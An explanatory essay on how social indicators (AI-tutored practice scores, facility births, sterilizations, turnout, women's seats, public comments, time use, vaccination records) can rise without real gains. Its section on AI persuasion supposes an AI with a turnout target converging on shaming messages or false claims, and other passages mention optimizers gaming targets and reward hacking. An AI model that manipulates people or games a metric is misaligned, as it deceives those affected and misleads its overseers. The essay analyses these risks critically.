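The clearest test so far of an AI raising an education indicator without the capability took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2025, ran an experiment there with nearly a thousand pupils. Each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions had three parts:

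1. A teacher went over a topic that the class had already covered.
2. Pupils worked through practice problems. Some classes had only their notes and textbook, and others also had one of two AI tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4.
3. All pupils took a closed-book exam without any AI. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

One tutor, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from the teachers, along with instructions to give hints and not answers. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives average scores for pupils without AI and the estimated effect of each tutor, which together produce these figures:

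| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

A school that reported practice scores could truthfully say that GPT Base had raised them by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. Compared with pupils who had never had AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower on the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored no higher.

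Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was pupils using the tutor as a crutch instead of working to understand the material. The pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" It answered correctly only 51% of the time, but its logical errors, by far the most common kind, lowered practice scores without clearly doing additional harm on the matching exam problems. A satisfaction survey would also have missed the problem, because pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

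This is a better test than the national cases for several reasons. Nobody falsified the practice scores. The school had assigned pupils to classes at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from ability or motivation. The exam measured nearly the same skills as the practice, within the same session. Practice scores also counted towards pupils' final grades, which gave pupils a reason to raise them however they could.

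The pupils did the optimizing here, since nobody had trained either tutor to raise scores. If a company rewarded a tutor for correct homework, the tutor might give answers away more readily than GPT Base did. But the experiment covers only one school and a model that is now three years old, and an exam on the same day can't measure what pupils remember in the spring.

### Later trials

Later trials disagree about whether AI helps people learn. They agree much more about the danger of judging learning by work done with AI.

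In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI. These students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI straight afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. (A gain of 0.2 standard deviations takes an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.) Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 across 14 other experiments that tested students without AI, so the Turkish result is at the pessimistic end.

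But the size of the gain on assisted work is a poor guide to what remains once the assistance ends. The next table compares AI users with similar people who had no AI. The programmers, aged 10 to 17, took part in a 2023 trial by Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes summarize.

| Learners and use of AI | Work assessed | Gain with AI (standard deviations) | Gain on later work without AI |
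|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils, GPT Base | Mathematics | 0.48 | −0.19 |
| Turkish pupils, GPT Tutor | Mathematics | 1.26 | −0.01 |
| Novice programmers, code generator | Programming | 1.67 | −0.05 |
| Undergraduates, AI wrote for them | Essay quality | 1.50 | −0.14 |
| Undergraduates, AI explained things | Essay quality | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The undergraduates who asked the AI for explanations submitted essays that were hardly better than average, and a university ranking students by those essays would have put them well below the ones who had the AI write. This comparison is weak on its own because students chose how to use the AI, and only 9% of users, probably about half a dozen people, simply had it write. However, Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards using AI for learning, and in four of them this raised later test scores.

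Other trials with tutoring software are encouraging. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 British pupils. Those who chatted with an AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who chatted with human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on material from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. To avoid reward hacking, the AI tutors never saw the final test, which removed the easiest way to raise scores without teaching. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils revising for British science exams with AI gained 0.33 standard deviations, but 31% of pupils dropped out before the final test, more of them from the group without AI.

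Longer trials in ordinary classes have had less favorable results. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Access to Khan Academy with its AI tutor raised mathematics achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy exercises without AI. Although 96% of pupils tried the tutor, the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and mostly sent bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts. A ministry that measured success by the number of pupils with an AI tutor would have greatly overstated the benefit.

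*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result. Among 2,379 undergraduates, access to a course's AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, apparently because students took less part in the rest of the course. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a 2026 study of an AI tool for teachers, led by Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish experiment. Pupils of weaker teachers scored lower on final exams after their teachers received the tool.

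In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 52 papers with strong causal evidence on AI in education. They judge that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than those who use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. No study yet shows whether any gains last for years, which matters most for a capability.

### Cash for giving birth in a facility

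India's Janani Suraksha Yojana, a "safe motherhood" scheme that began in 2005, pays women to give birth in a health facility. The government wanted to reduce maternal deaths and expected more facility births to do that. *Program evaluation of the Janani Suraksha Yojna* (Ved, Sundararaman and colleagues, 2012) reports that a rural woman in one of the states with the fewest facility births could receive 1,400 rupees for a facility birth or 500 for a home birth. The scheme also pays the village health workers who follow each pregnancy, according to *A decade of conditional cash transfer programs for reproductive health in India*.

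The payments raised the indicator sharply. Randive, Diwan and De Costa (2013), in *India’s Conditional Cash Transfer Programme (the JSY) to Promote Institutional Birth*, found that facility births in nine poorer states rose from 20% to 49% of all births in five years. But districts with more facility births did not have significantly lower maternal mortality after adjusting for other differences. Ng, Misra and colleagues (2014), in *An assessment of the impact of the JSY cash transfer program*, followed the districts of Madhya Pradesh from 2005 to 2010 and also found no significant link between the scheme and falling maternal mortality.

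The evidence on newborns is mixed. Stephen Lim and colleagues, in a 2010 evaluation in *The Lancet*, estimated that the payments prevented about 2.3 newborn deaths per 1,000 live births, but the estimate depended on the method. Timothy Powell-Jackson and colleagues, in a 2015 study, compared districts as the scheme expanded and found no strong evidence of fewer newborn deaths. They also found that some women had switched from private clinics to public ones, which counts as a success for the scheme even though it gives these women no care they lacked before.

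Poor care is the most convincing explanation for the gap. A hospital birth saves a mother's life mainly when there are complications and the staff can treat them. In 2014 Sarika Chaturvedi and colleagues tested nurses who attended births under the scheme in Madhya Pradesh on written cases of obstetric emergencies, and the average score was 5.4 out of 20. The scheme paid women to come to the hospital, but nobody's payment depended on what happened after they arrived.

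The women in most danger may also have been the least likely to come to a facility. Someone who lives hours from a road gains little from a payment at the hospital, so the births that moved into facilities may have been mostly the safer ones. An optimizer rewarded for each facility birth would target these lower-risk women, much as one minimizing the MPI would start with the least poor.

A third possibility is that the scheme saved mothers' lives but the studies could not detect it. An Indian district of average size might have 40,000 births a year. At 250 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, that is 100 deaths, and chance alone would typically change that number by about ten in either direction. If the scheme prevented one death in ten, the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance in any one district. Maternal mortality in India fell from 254 deaths per 100,000 births in 2004–06 to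 167 in 2011–13, and the scheme may deserve some of the credit. Facility births seem to have overstated the improvement, but the studies do not rule one out.

### Counting healthy years instead

The obvious remedy is to measure outcomes such as healthy life expectancy, which a ministry can't raise by moving births into wards with untrained staff. Healthy life expectancy is the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health at current rates of death and illness. Statisticians estimate the years that people live at each age, subtract a share for illness and disability, and add up the rest. If people live to 70 on average and lose the equivalent of nine years to poor health, healthy life expectancy is 61.

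Life expectancy barely responds to some very good policies. In a country with 200 maternal deaths per 100,000 births and an average of 2.5 children per woman, about one woman in 200 dies from pregnancy or childbirth, losing perhaps 45 years of life. Preventing all these deaths would add less than three months to women's life expectancy and about six weeks to the national average. A bad flu season or a new estimate of deaths from heart disease could hide that gain.

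Attributing changes in health to particular actions is just as hard. Healthy life expectancy depends on wages, roads, smoking and the weather as well as on hospitals, and the benefits of better childhood nutrition may take fifty years to appear. Many poor countries do not register all deaths, so part of the figure comes from statistical models. If an official or AI system were judged on one year's change, the result would depend largely on things they had not done.

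A compromise is to count services only when they are good enough to help, which health researchers call effective coverage. For childbirth, this could mean the share of women with severe bleeding who received the right treatment in time. This measure responds within months and is a much closer proxy for survival than place of birth. However, somebody has to check the treatment, and it should not be the hospital that gave it.

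### India's sterilization targets

Better care would not have solved the problem with India's sterilization campaign of 1975–77. Sterilization is useful to people who want no more children, and a health ministry might reasonably count operations as a sign of access to family planning. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency, which suspended many civil liberties, and then pressed the states to meet sterilization targets.

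According to the Shah Commission, the official inquiry that followed, doctors performed about 2.6 million sterilizations in 1975–76, slightly above the target of 2.5 million, and 8.1 million in 1976–77, almost twice the target of 4.3 million. State governments had passed quotas down to teachers and other officials, some of whom lost pay if they recruited too few people. Authorities required a sterilization certificate for ration cards, licences and housing, and in some places police rounded men up. The commission recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilized.

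Most of those 8.1 million operations took place, so an honest count would have been no safeguard. Nussbaum's list includes choice about having children under bodily integrity, so the campaign destroyed the capability that its indicator was supposed to represent. Voters removed the government in March 1977, and sterilizations fell below one million the following year, which is the best evidence of how few people had wanted the operation on those terms.

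### Withdrawal and refusal

The Turkish exam and the Indian campaign suggest asking, of any rise in an indicator, whether the gain lasts after the help stops and whether the person could have refused the service without losing anything they were otherwise entitled to.

Both tests are needed. GPT Base passes the refusal test, since pupils were free to ignore it and use their textbooks, but its gains disappeared once pupils could no longer use it. Forced sterilization fails the refusal test, but it would pass a test of whether its effects last, because they are lifelong.

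The withdrawal test has an important exception. A short-sighted man cannot read road signs without his glasses, but they still give him a real capability, as a wheelchair or a water supply does. AI may well be a similar aid for routine calculation, and if pupils will always have it, testing that skill without AI may be as pointless as an eye test without glasses. But the man with glasses still does his own reading, while pupils who asked GPT Base for the answer did not do their own reasoning and were in a poor position to notice that half the answers were wrong. Nussbaum's list also includes being able to think for oneself, which no tool can do for a person.

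When people will keep the help they receive, it is better to ask how secure their access to it is. A man who owns his glasses can rely on them, while a pupil who needs a subscription to reason well can lose that ability when the school's budget changes. Whoever runs the test should decide beforehand whether people will keep the help, because a company with excellent assisted scores has an interest in claiming that they will.

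Refusal is partly a matter of degree. Under the rules, a woman who gave birth at home in rural Bihar lost 900 rupees, the difference between the two payments. This looks more like missing out on a reward than being punished. But Ved and colleagues report that many women were denied the smaller payment because they were under 19, already had several children or lacked a poverty card. Staying at home cost these women the full 1,400 rupees, and a health worker who was paid for facility births might be at the door. The scheme still seems acceptable by this test, but less comfortably than its rules suggest.

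Some services should fail the refusal test. A ten-year-old is not allowed to refuse school, for the reason Nussbaum gives, and a household that refuses a toilet can make its neighbours ill. A government that overrides refusal should at least have to show that the service works, so the withdrawal test matters more here. Compelling children to attend school is defensible when they learn to read there, but not just to raise the enrolment rate.

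Both tests are practical if someone plans for them. A school can set an unaided exam every term, and a ministry can stop a reminder or a bonus for a random sample of people and see what they do, though it can't withdraw essential treatment such as insulin. To test refusal, an inspector can find people who said no and check what happened to their benefits, their jobs and their children's school places. If an AI system delivers the service and nobody has said no, the inspector should read what the system told the people using it.

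## Political participation and time use

Voting gives people power only if the count can change who governs. Statisticians usually judge political freedom by how many people take part, using turnout, the share of parliamentary seats that women hold, and sometimes the number of public comments on proposed rules. A government can raise all three figures without giving up control of any important decision.

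### Turnout

Turnout is meant to indicate whether citizens can choose their government, but it can be high where they have little choice. At Rwanda's presidential election in July 2024, official turnout was 98% and Paul Kagame, president since 2000, won 99% of the vote. The electoral commission had let only two challengers stand. In Switzerland, where citizens also vote on national laws several times a year, turnout at the 2023 federal election was under 47%. Officials trying to meet a turnout target would therefore have more reason to copy Rwanda than Switzerland.

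Editing the voter register could also raise measured turnout. If 60 of 100 registered voters vote, removing 20 of the 40 who don't raises turnout from 60% to 75%.

Compulsory voting is a more honest way to raise turnout. Australia introduced it for federal elections in 1924, and turnout rose from below 60% in 1922 to above 91% in 1925. The law did not extend the right to vote to anyone who had lacked it. Most Aboriginal people could not vote in federal elections until 1962, and their exclusion did not lower turnout because it is measured as a share of registered voters. The law also removed the option of staying home, which Nussbaum objects to on behalf of the Amish, though Australia now excuses people whose religion forbids voting.

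Still, compulsory voting can give people influence they previously had only in theory. Before Australia adopted it, wealthy Australians voted much more than working-class ones. Anthony Fowler, a political scientist, compared states that made voting compulsory at different times, and estimated in 2013 that the change raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of the vote by 7 to 10 points. Workers could already vote, but one worker's vote achieves little if the others stay home. A government that fines people for not voting also has to make voting possible. Australia votes on Saturdays and sends mobile polling teams to hospitals and remote settlements. Refusing is also easy, because the fine is 20 dollars and anyone can hand in a blank ballot.

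The Australian result doesn't hold everywhere. Mitchell Hoffman, Gianmarco León and María Lombardi found in 2017 that compulsory voting in Austrian states raised turnout from about 80% to 90% but changed neither election results nor public spending. The most likely explanation is that Austria had fewer nonvoters than Australia, and that they wanted much the same things as everyone else.

### Seats held by women

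The share of women in parliament is meant to measure whether women can win office and influence laws. More than 100 countries, many of them not democracies, have electoral quotas for women. In the United Arab Emirates, women have held half the seats in the Federal National Council since 2019. But the council only advises the government, and the country's rulers appoint half of its 40 members.

Autocracies may adopt gender quotas partly for their reputation abroad. Bush and Zetterberg (2020), in *Gender Quotas and International Reputation*, used surveys in Sweden and the United States to test whether this works. Respondents read about a made-up developing country that held elections but was an autocracy. The researchers varied whether the country had a gender quota and how many of its members of parliament were women. They then asked how democratic the country was and whether it should get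 aid.

A higher share of women in parliament increased support for aid among both Americans and Swedes. The existence of a quota increased it only among Americans. Swedes, but not Americans, also judged the recipient country more democratic when more women sat in its parliament. The country was an autocracy in every version, so the Swedes credited it with political freedom that its people did not have.

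Women's share of seats has some effect even on how people view a real country. *Is Gender Diplomacy Effective?* reports an experiment in which 1,241 Americans saw text and photographs showing the Emirates' council as either all male or gender-balanced. The balanced version improved their general view of the country but had a smaller effect on their support for security cooperation.

Professionals seem less impressed by quotas. In *International Rewards for Gender Equality Reforms in Autocracies*, Bush, Donno and Zetterberg put similar choices to people who work in development and democracy promotion. In an early version of the study, with 108 respondents, giving opposition parties more freedom had a large effect on both perceived democracy and willingness to give aid. Quotas had a smaller effect on perceived democracy and none on willingness to give aid. An autocrat might still prefer quotas,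 because freer opposition parties could remove him from office.

India has the best evidence that quotas can shift real power, because a 1993 reform reserved the leadership of a third of village councils for women, and several states chose the villages at random. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found in 2004 that, among 265 councils, those with a reserved post invested more in drinking water, which women in these villages complained about more often than men did. Lori Beaman and colleagues found in 2012 that after two terms under a female leader, the gap between girls' and boys' aspirations had narrowed by about a third, and girls were doing less housework.

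Political quotas can also pass the withdrawal test, meaning that the gains last after the quota ends. Rikhil Bhavnani found in 2009 that women running for Mumbai city council seats open to everyone were about five times as likely to win if the seat had been reserved for women at the previous election.

The Indian councils had budgets, but the Emirates' council cannot pass laws. Anyone using the share of women as an indicator should also check what the body can decide and whether its members can vote against the government without losing their seats. These checks matter in democracies too, since some Indian women leaders' husbands ran the council for them.

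### Public comments

American agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations. A large number of comments should show that people outside government have a say in the result. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not block or slow particular websites. It received a record of more than 22 million comments. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that 18 million of them were fake.

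There were fake comments on both sides. About 8.5 million came from a secret campaign that the broadband industry funded to support the repeal. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that these used the names and details of real people who had not agreed to it. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student in California apparently sent another 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rules.

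The broadband companies hired firms to collect comments, and three of those firms submitted invented ones. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* says the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and that investigators found no evidence that the companies knew directly about the fraud. A company that pays for comments without checking them gives its contractor an incentive to invent them, just as a ministry that pays a school per enrolled pupil gives it an incentive to inflate enrollment.

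At the time, the comments could still provide some evidence of public opinion. Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, set aside the duplicates and form letters and found that 99.7% of the remaining 800,000 or so comments opposed the repeal. His method assumed that a unique comment took somebody a few minutes to write. A current AI model can write a million comments in different styles, so uniqueness is no longer much evidence that a person wrote a comment. The commission repealed the rules anyway in December 2017, so even the genuine comments are a poor measure of their writers' influence.

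### Could an AI talk people into voting?

An AI system with a turnout target could raise turnout without false records or fines if it could persuade people to vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can move people to act. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, AI changed political opinions more than ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

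In the fourth experiment, British participants chatted by text, typically for ten minutes, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7. About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1, and neither conversation had any detectable effect on what they gave.

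In an earlier paper from the same group, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

Across 15 versions of the AI, how much the conversations changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures they produced (correlation 0.05). Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. Helping them plan when and how to act increased signatures more, mostly among people who already supported the cause.

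A persuasive AI could quite likely raise turnout. As with signing a petition, many people who don't vote have nothing against doing so. The fading of the effect on donations matters less for voting, because a system could talk to each voter the day before the election. The size of any increase is unknown, because neither paper measured turnout, the participants were paid to have the conversation, and voting takes more effort than giving away part of a bonus.

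Higher turnout would also be weak evidence that people are freer. An AI might raise turnout by telling a cleaner that her polling station opens at seven and that she can vote before work, which gives her a new option if she had thought she couldn't. It might also do so by making her ashamed to stay at home. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested a similar kind of pressure by post before a 2006 primary election in Michigan. One of their letters listed which of the recipient's neighbours had voted recently and promised an updated list after the election. It raised turnout from 29.7% to 37.8%, while a letter about civic duty raised it by less than two points. A system that tried many messages and kept the one that raised turnout most would quickly find the shaming letter.

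False claims could also persuade people to vote. In the opinion experiments, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A voter might believe an AI that invented a fine for not voting.

An AI that raises turnout can also change who wins, depending on whom it persuades to vote. Suppose a town has 1,000 supporters of each of two parties, and 600 on each side vote. If an AI persuades another 100 supporters of one party to vote, turnout rises from 60% to 65% and a tie becomes a win by 700 to 600. If it had persuaded 50 from each side instead, turnout would still have risen to 65%, but the vote would have remained tied.

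### Unpaid work and spare time

Time use has been getting more official attention than political participation. For example, *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, has a 31-indicator dashboard that includes unpaid work but has no indicator of political participation.

Time-use figures come from diaries in which people record what they did during a day, often in ten-minute slots. Statisticians sort the entries into paid work, unpaid work, self-care and free time. The usual indicator of unpaid work is the share of the day that women and men spend on housework and care. In 2018 the International Labour Organization put the world averages at 4 hours 25 minutes a day for women and 1 hour 23 minutes for men. National accounts leave out nearly all of this work, and *Time Use*, an essay on why Bhutan surveys time use, argues that the omission can lead governments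 to adopt harmful policies.

A fall in unpaid work may be very good news, as when a woman gets a tap in her yard and no longer spends two hours a day fetching water. But her unpaid hours also fall if she becomes too exhausted to look after her sick mother, or if her nine-year-old daughter takes over the cooking and the survey only covers adults. The gap between women and men narrows in all three cases, even if the men do no more unpaid work. Time-use diaries also tend to record one main activity at a time, so a mother who watches television while listening for a baby may appear to be at leisure, although she can't leave the house.

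Spare time, the time left after paid work, housework and self-care, is a flawed indicator because it rises when people lose their jobs. Someone who loses a 58-hour-a-week job gains 58 spare hours a week, so a government that measured success by spare time could present a recession as progress.

Comparing groups by their free time can be misleading. Gautham's *Household Production Time and Inequality* reports that from 2003 to 2023, American single parents had 107 hours of rest and leisure a week, while married parents who both had jobs had 96. But 36% of the single parents were poor, compared with 2% of the couples. An optimizer that used only hours would rank the couples as needing more help.

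### Discretionary time

The political philosopher Robert Goodin and his co-authors wanted to separate people who work long hours by choice from people who have to. Rice, Goodin and Parpo (2006), in *The Temporal Welfare State*, define discretionary time as

168 − necessary paid work − necessary housework − necessary self-care

The formula for spare time is the same, except that it subtracts the hours people actually spend on each. Rice and colleagues compare measuring spare time to judging a millionaire's wealth by what is left after buying designer clothes and mansions.

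Suppose a bookkeeper and a cleaner each support a family that needs $760 a week to stay above the poverty line. The bookkeeper earns $20 an hour after tax and reaches the line in 38 hours. The cleaner earns $13.10 and needs 58. Both work 58 hours, and both need all the time they spend on housework and self-care.

| Hours a week | Bookkeeper | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 65 | 65 |
| Housework | 15 | 15 |
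| Paid work done | 58 | 58 |
| **Spare time** | **30** | **30** |
| Paid work needed | 38 | 58 |
| **Discretionary time** | **50** | **30** |

A time diary would show the same week for a bookkeeper who could work 20 fewer hours and still keep the family out of poverty and a cleaner who could not work even one hour less. The bookkeeper chooses to work those 20 hours, as someone fasting chooses not to eat, but the cleaner has to work every hour.

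To apply this to a whole country, the team had to decide how much time people need for each activity. They counted necessary paid work as the hours a person must work at their own wage to reach the poverty line, set at half the median income adjusted for household size. They set necessary housework at half of what the median person in the same kind of household does. For self-care they used four-fifths instead of half, because hardly anyone sleeps twice as much as they need to.

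These fractions are conventions. In Australian data from 1992, lone mothers and childless women in two-earner couples both had about 30 spare hours a week, but the lone mothers had about 60 discretionary hours and the childless women 87. Robert Goodin said in a Public Ethics Radio interview (*Transcript of Episode 6, Robert Goodin and Lina Eriksson on Discretionary Time*, 2008) that people in Sweden and Finland had about ten more discretionary hours a week than Australians and Americans. Taxes, benefits and childcare subsidies gave lone mothers about six extra hours in most of the countries studied, but in Germany they took six away.

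Goodin also hoped that statistics offices would publish figures for discretionary time, so that policy-makers could work on "how to make that number better". Discretionary time would be a clearly better target than spare time. Laying off the cleaner would not raise her discretionary time, as long as statisticians kept using the wage she could earn. Raising her wage to the bookkeeper's would add 20 hours.

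But the standards of necessity move with everyone else's behaviour. If a recession cut the median income by a tenth, the poverty line would drop to $684. The cleaner, on the same wage, would then need only 52 hours of paid work, and her discretionary time would rise by almost six hours although nothing in her life had changed. Similarly, if the median person in households like hers cut housework from 30 hours to 24 by leaving elderly relatives alone, the standard would fall from 15 hours to 12, and everyone in such households would gain three discretionary hours. Fixing the standards in advance would prevent both effects, though the standards would need revising now and then as real needs change.

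The measure also assumes that people can choose their hours. Eriksson's example of free choice is a corporate lawyer who works 60 hours a week and could settle for a less demanding life. But a bookkeeper whose employer offers 58 hours or nothing has those 20 extra hours only if another job is available. Free time is also of limited use without money, which is a good reason to measure time poverty and income poverty jointly, as Dorn (2026) does.

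### Bhutan's eight hours

Bhutan's official Gross National Happiness index, which includes time use, has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains. It applies Alkire and Foster's counting method to what people have instead of what they lack. Each indicator has a sufficiency threshold, and anyone who reaches it in at least 66% of the weighted indicators counts as happy.

The time-use domain has two thresholds. A person is sufficient in work if they work no more than eight hours a day, and in sleep if they sleep at least eight. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies, which compiles the index, counts unpaid caregiving and running the household as work, so a mother does not meet the work threshold merely because her work is unpaid. The nights farmers spend guarding crops from wild animals also count as work.

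The eight-hour limit fits Bhutan's labour law, which allows 48 regular hours a week, or six eight-hour days. But employed people worked an average of 54.4 hours a week in 2022 and 50.3 in 2024, according to Asia News Network's *Bhutan's working hours* (2025), which attributes the long hours to low wages and a minimum wage that had not risen since 2017. Many workers therefore need to work long days, yet the same threshold applies to a hotel cleaner who needs the overtime and a monk who likes to work late.

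A fixed threshold has the advantage that a recession cannot move it, but the index then counts only changes that cross it. Someone whose working day falls from 14 hours to 9 gains nothing in the index, while someone whose day falls from 8 hours 10 minutes to 8 hours gains a full indicator.

Losing a job can even raise a person's happiness score. The work indicator carries half of its domain's weight, or 5.6% of the total, and household income carries 3.7%. A man who worked ten hours a day and scored 65% would lose 3.7 points if his dismissal pushed the family below the income threshold, but he would gain 5.6 for his shorter working day. The index would then classify him as happy, with a score of 66.9%. The life-satisfaction indicator, also worth 3.7%, is a partial safeguard. If his satisfaction fell below the threshold, as it well might, his score would be about 63%.

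In politics, the same index gives more weight to taking part than to having the freedom to take part. A person is sufficient in political participation if they intend to vote at the next election and went to at least one community meeting in the past year. That indicator has four times the weight of the one on fundamental rights, which is based on whether people say they have freedom of speech, the right to vote and five other rights. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023) acknowledges that political participation fell between 2015 and 2022, even though the index rose from 0.756 to 0.781. The centre attributes the fall to the pandemic, and better housing, incomes and schooling more than offset it in the total.

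## False records and how to check them

The easiest way to raise an indicator is to change the record without changing people's lives. Adding a pupil to a register takes a few seconds, but providing a real school place requires a teacher and a road to the school. Researchers can rarely tell from the records alone how often they are falsified, so they compare them with sources that the record-keepers do not control, such as household surveys or satellite images.

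### Paid by the dose, paid by the pupil

In 2000 Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccination in poor countries, began paying governments for each additional child who received the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). Gavi used the governments' own health records to count the children. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared those records with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families which vaccines their children have had. They estimate that the payments led governments in 41 African countries to overstate DTP3 coverage by about 5%.

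The measles figures make this estimate more convincing. The scheme paid nothing for measles doses, and the overstatement of measles coverage stayed constant over the same period, according to the Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014). Outdated population figures or badly trained clerks would probably have distorted the figures for both vaccines.

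A 2008 study by Stephen Lim and colleagues had found a much larger gap. HealthDay's *Independent Audit of Global Child Immunizations Urged* reports that official figures showed nearly 14 million additional children vaccinated, while surveys implied only 7.4 million. At $20 a child, Gavi had paid $290 million when it owed $150 million. The two results are closer than they look because Lim's team counted only the increase. If true coverage rises from 60% to 65% and a government overstates the new level by 5%, it reports 68.25%. The reported increase is then 8.25 points instead of 5, which is 65% too large.

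Gavi disputed the 2008 study in its *Immunisation services support (ISS) update*, objecting that the researchers had relied on modelling and household surveys. It also said that the World Health Organization and UNICEF review governments' figures before Gavi's committee sees them. Where few families keep a vaccination card, surveys do depend on mothers' memories, and mothers may forget one dose of three. But forgetting does not explain why the gap widened once Gavi started paying.

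Official records also showed faster growth in school enrolment than surveys did. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* reports a gap of 3.1 percentage points, or about a third more growth, across 46 surveys in 21 African countries. The gap depended heavily on how schools were funded. It averaged 2.4 points while parents paid fees, and grew by roughly 10 points after governments abolished them. In Kenya and Rwanda, two of the worst cases, the gap appeared when the government began giving schools a grant for each pupil. In Tanzania, official figures suggested that nearly every child was enrolled, but surveys found one in six children aged 7 to 13 out of school.

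Some of that gap arose without deceit, because free schooling also attracts children who enrol and then stop coming. But the grants gave head teachers little reason to remove these children from the register.

Sandefur and Glassman distinguish between governments that misled foreign donors about vaccination and schools that misled their own governments about enrolment. A ministry that pays for pupils who don't exist loses money, so it has a reason to send inspectors. But a ministry that receives $20 from a donor for each child it lists as vaccinated has no such reason, so the donor has to arrange the checks.

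### Random back-checks

The simplest check is to pick entries from a register at random and visit the people named in them. If 5% of the entries are false, an inspector who checks 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, whether the register lists a thousand children or a million. If only 1% are false, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same chance.

Finding a false entry is easier than deterring one. If an inspector checks 2% of entries and each false entry earns a clinic $20, cheating pays on average unless the clinic loses about $1,000 for each one found. Few governments would fine a village clinic that much. More frequent checks allow smaller penalties. In an experiment published in 2007 on road projects in 608 Indonesian villages, Benjamin Olken found that raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of spending that went missing by about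 eight percentage points, although much was still missing.

Ordinary mistakes also make fraud harder to spot. In a project described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Strengthening State Capacity in Health with Administrative Data in Sierra Leone*, researchers compared clinic registers with their own survey of children. The clinics had correctly recorded the immunizations of 79% of the children in the existing register and 72% in a new one. With so many errors, one mismatch is poor evidence of cheating. The direction of the errors is better evidence, because careless clerks both omit real doses and add false ones, while a clinic paid by the dose has a reason only to add false ones.

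An impossible entry is not always fraudulent. In April 2025, the US Department of Government Efficiency announced that people over 115 and people not yet born were claiming unemployment benefits. Liu and boyd (2026) explain in *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"* that officials had created these records to help fight fraud, and that nobody was receiving the money. Software that deleted every implausible record would have removed this safeguard.

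Gavi had ended its original payment scheme by 2014 and was moving to better verification. McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, welcomed the change and cited World Bank experience that independent checks are not especially expensive. But the problem continued after the scheme ended. A later post by the Center for Global Development found that countries, especially the poorest, had become increasingly over-optimistic about their vaccination rates over the past few decades.

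### Economic growth seen from space

Nobody can observe national income directly, but researchers can check reported growth against satellite measurements of light at night, which increases as economies grow and is hard for a statistics office to fake. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, used these measurements to ask whether the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies.

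Martínez compared official GDP growth with night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He estimates that autocracies overstated yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7% (Becker Friedman Institute, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*). Differences in economic structure and development, which could make autocracies produce less light, did not account for the result. The overstatement was larger where a government had more to gain from exaggerating or faced fewer constraints.

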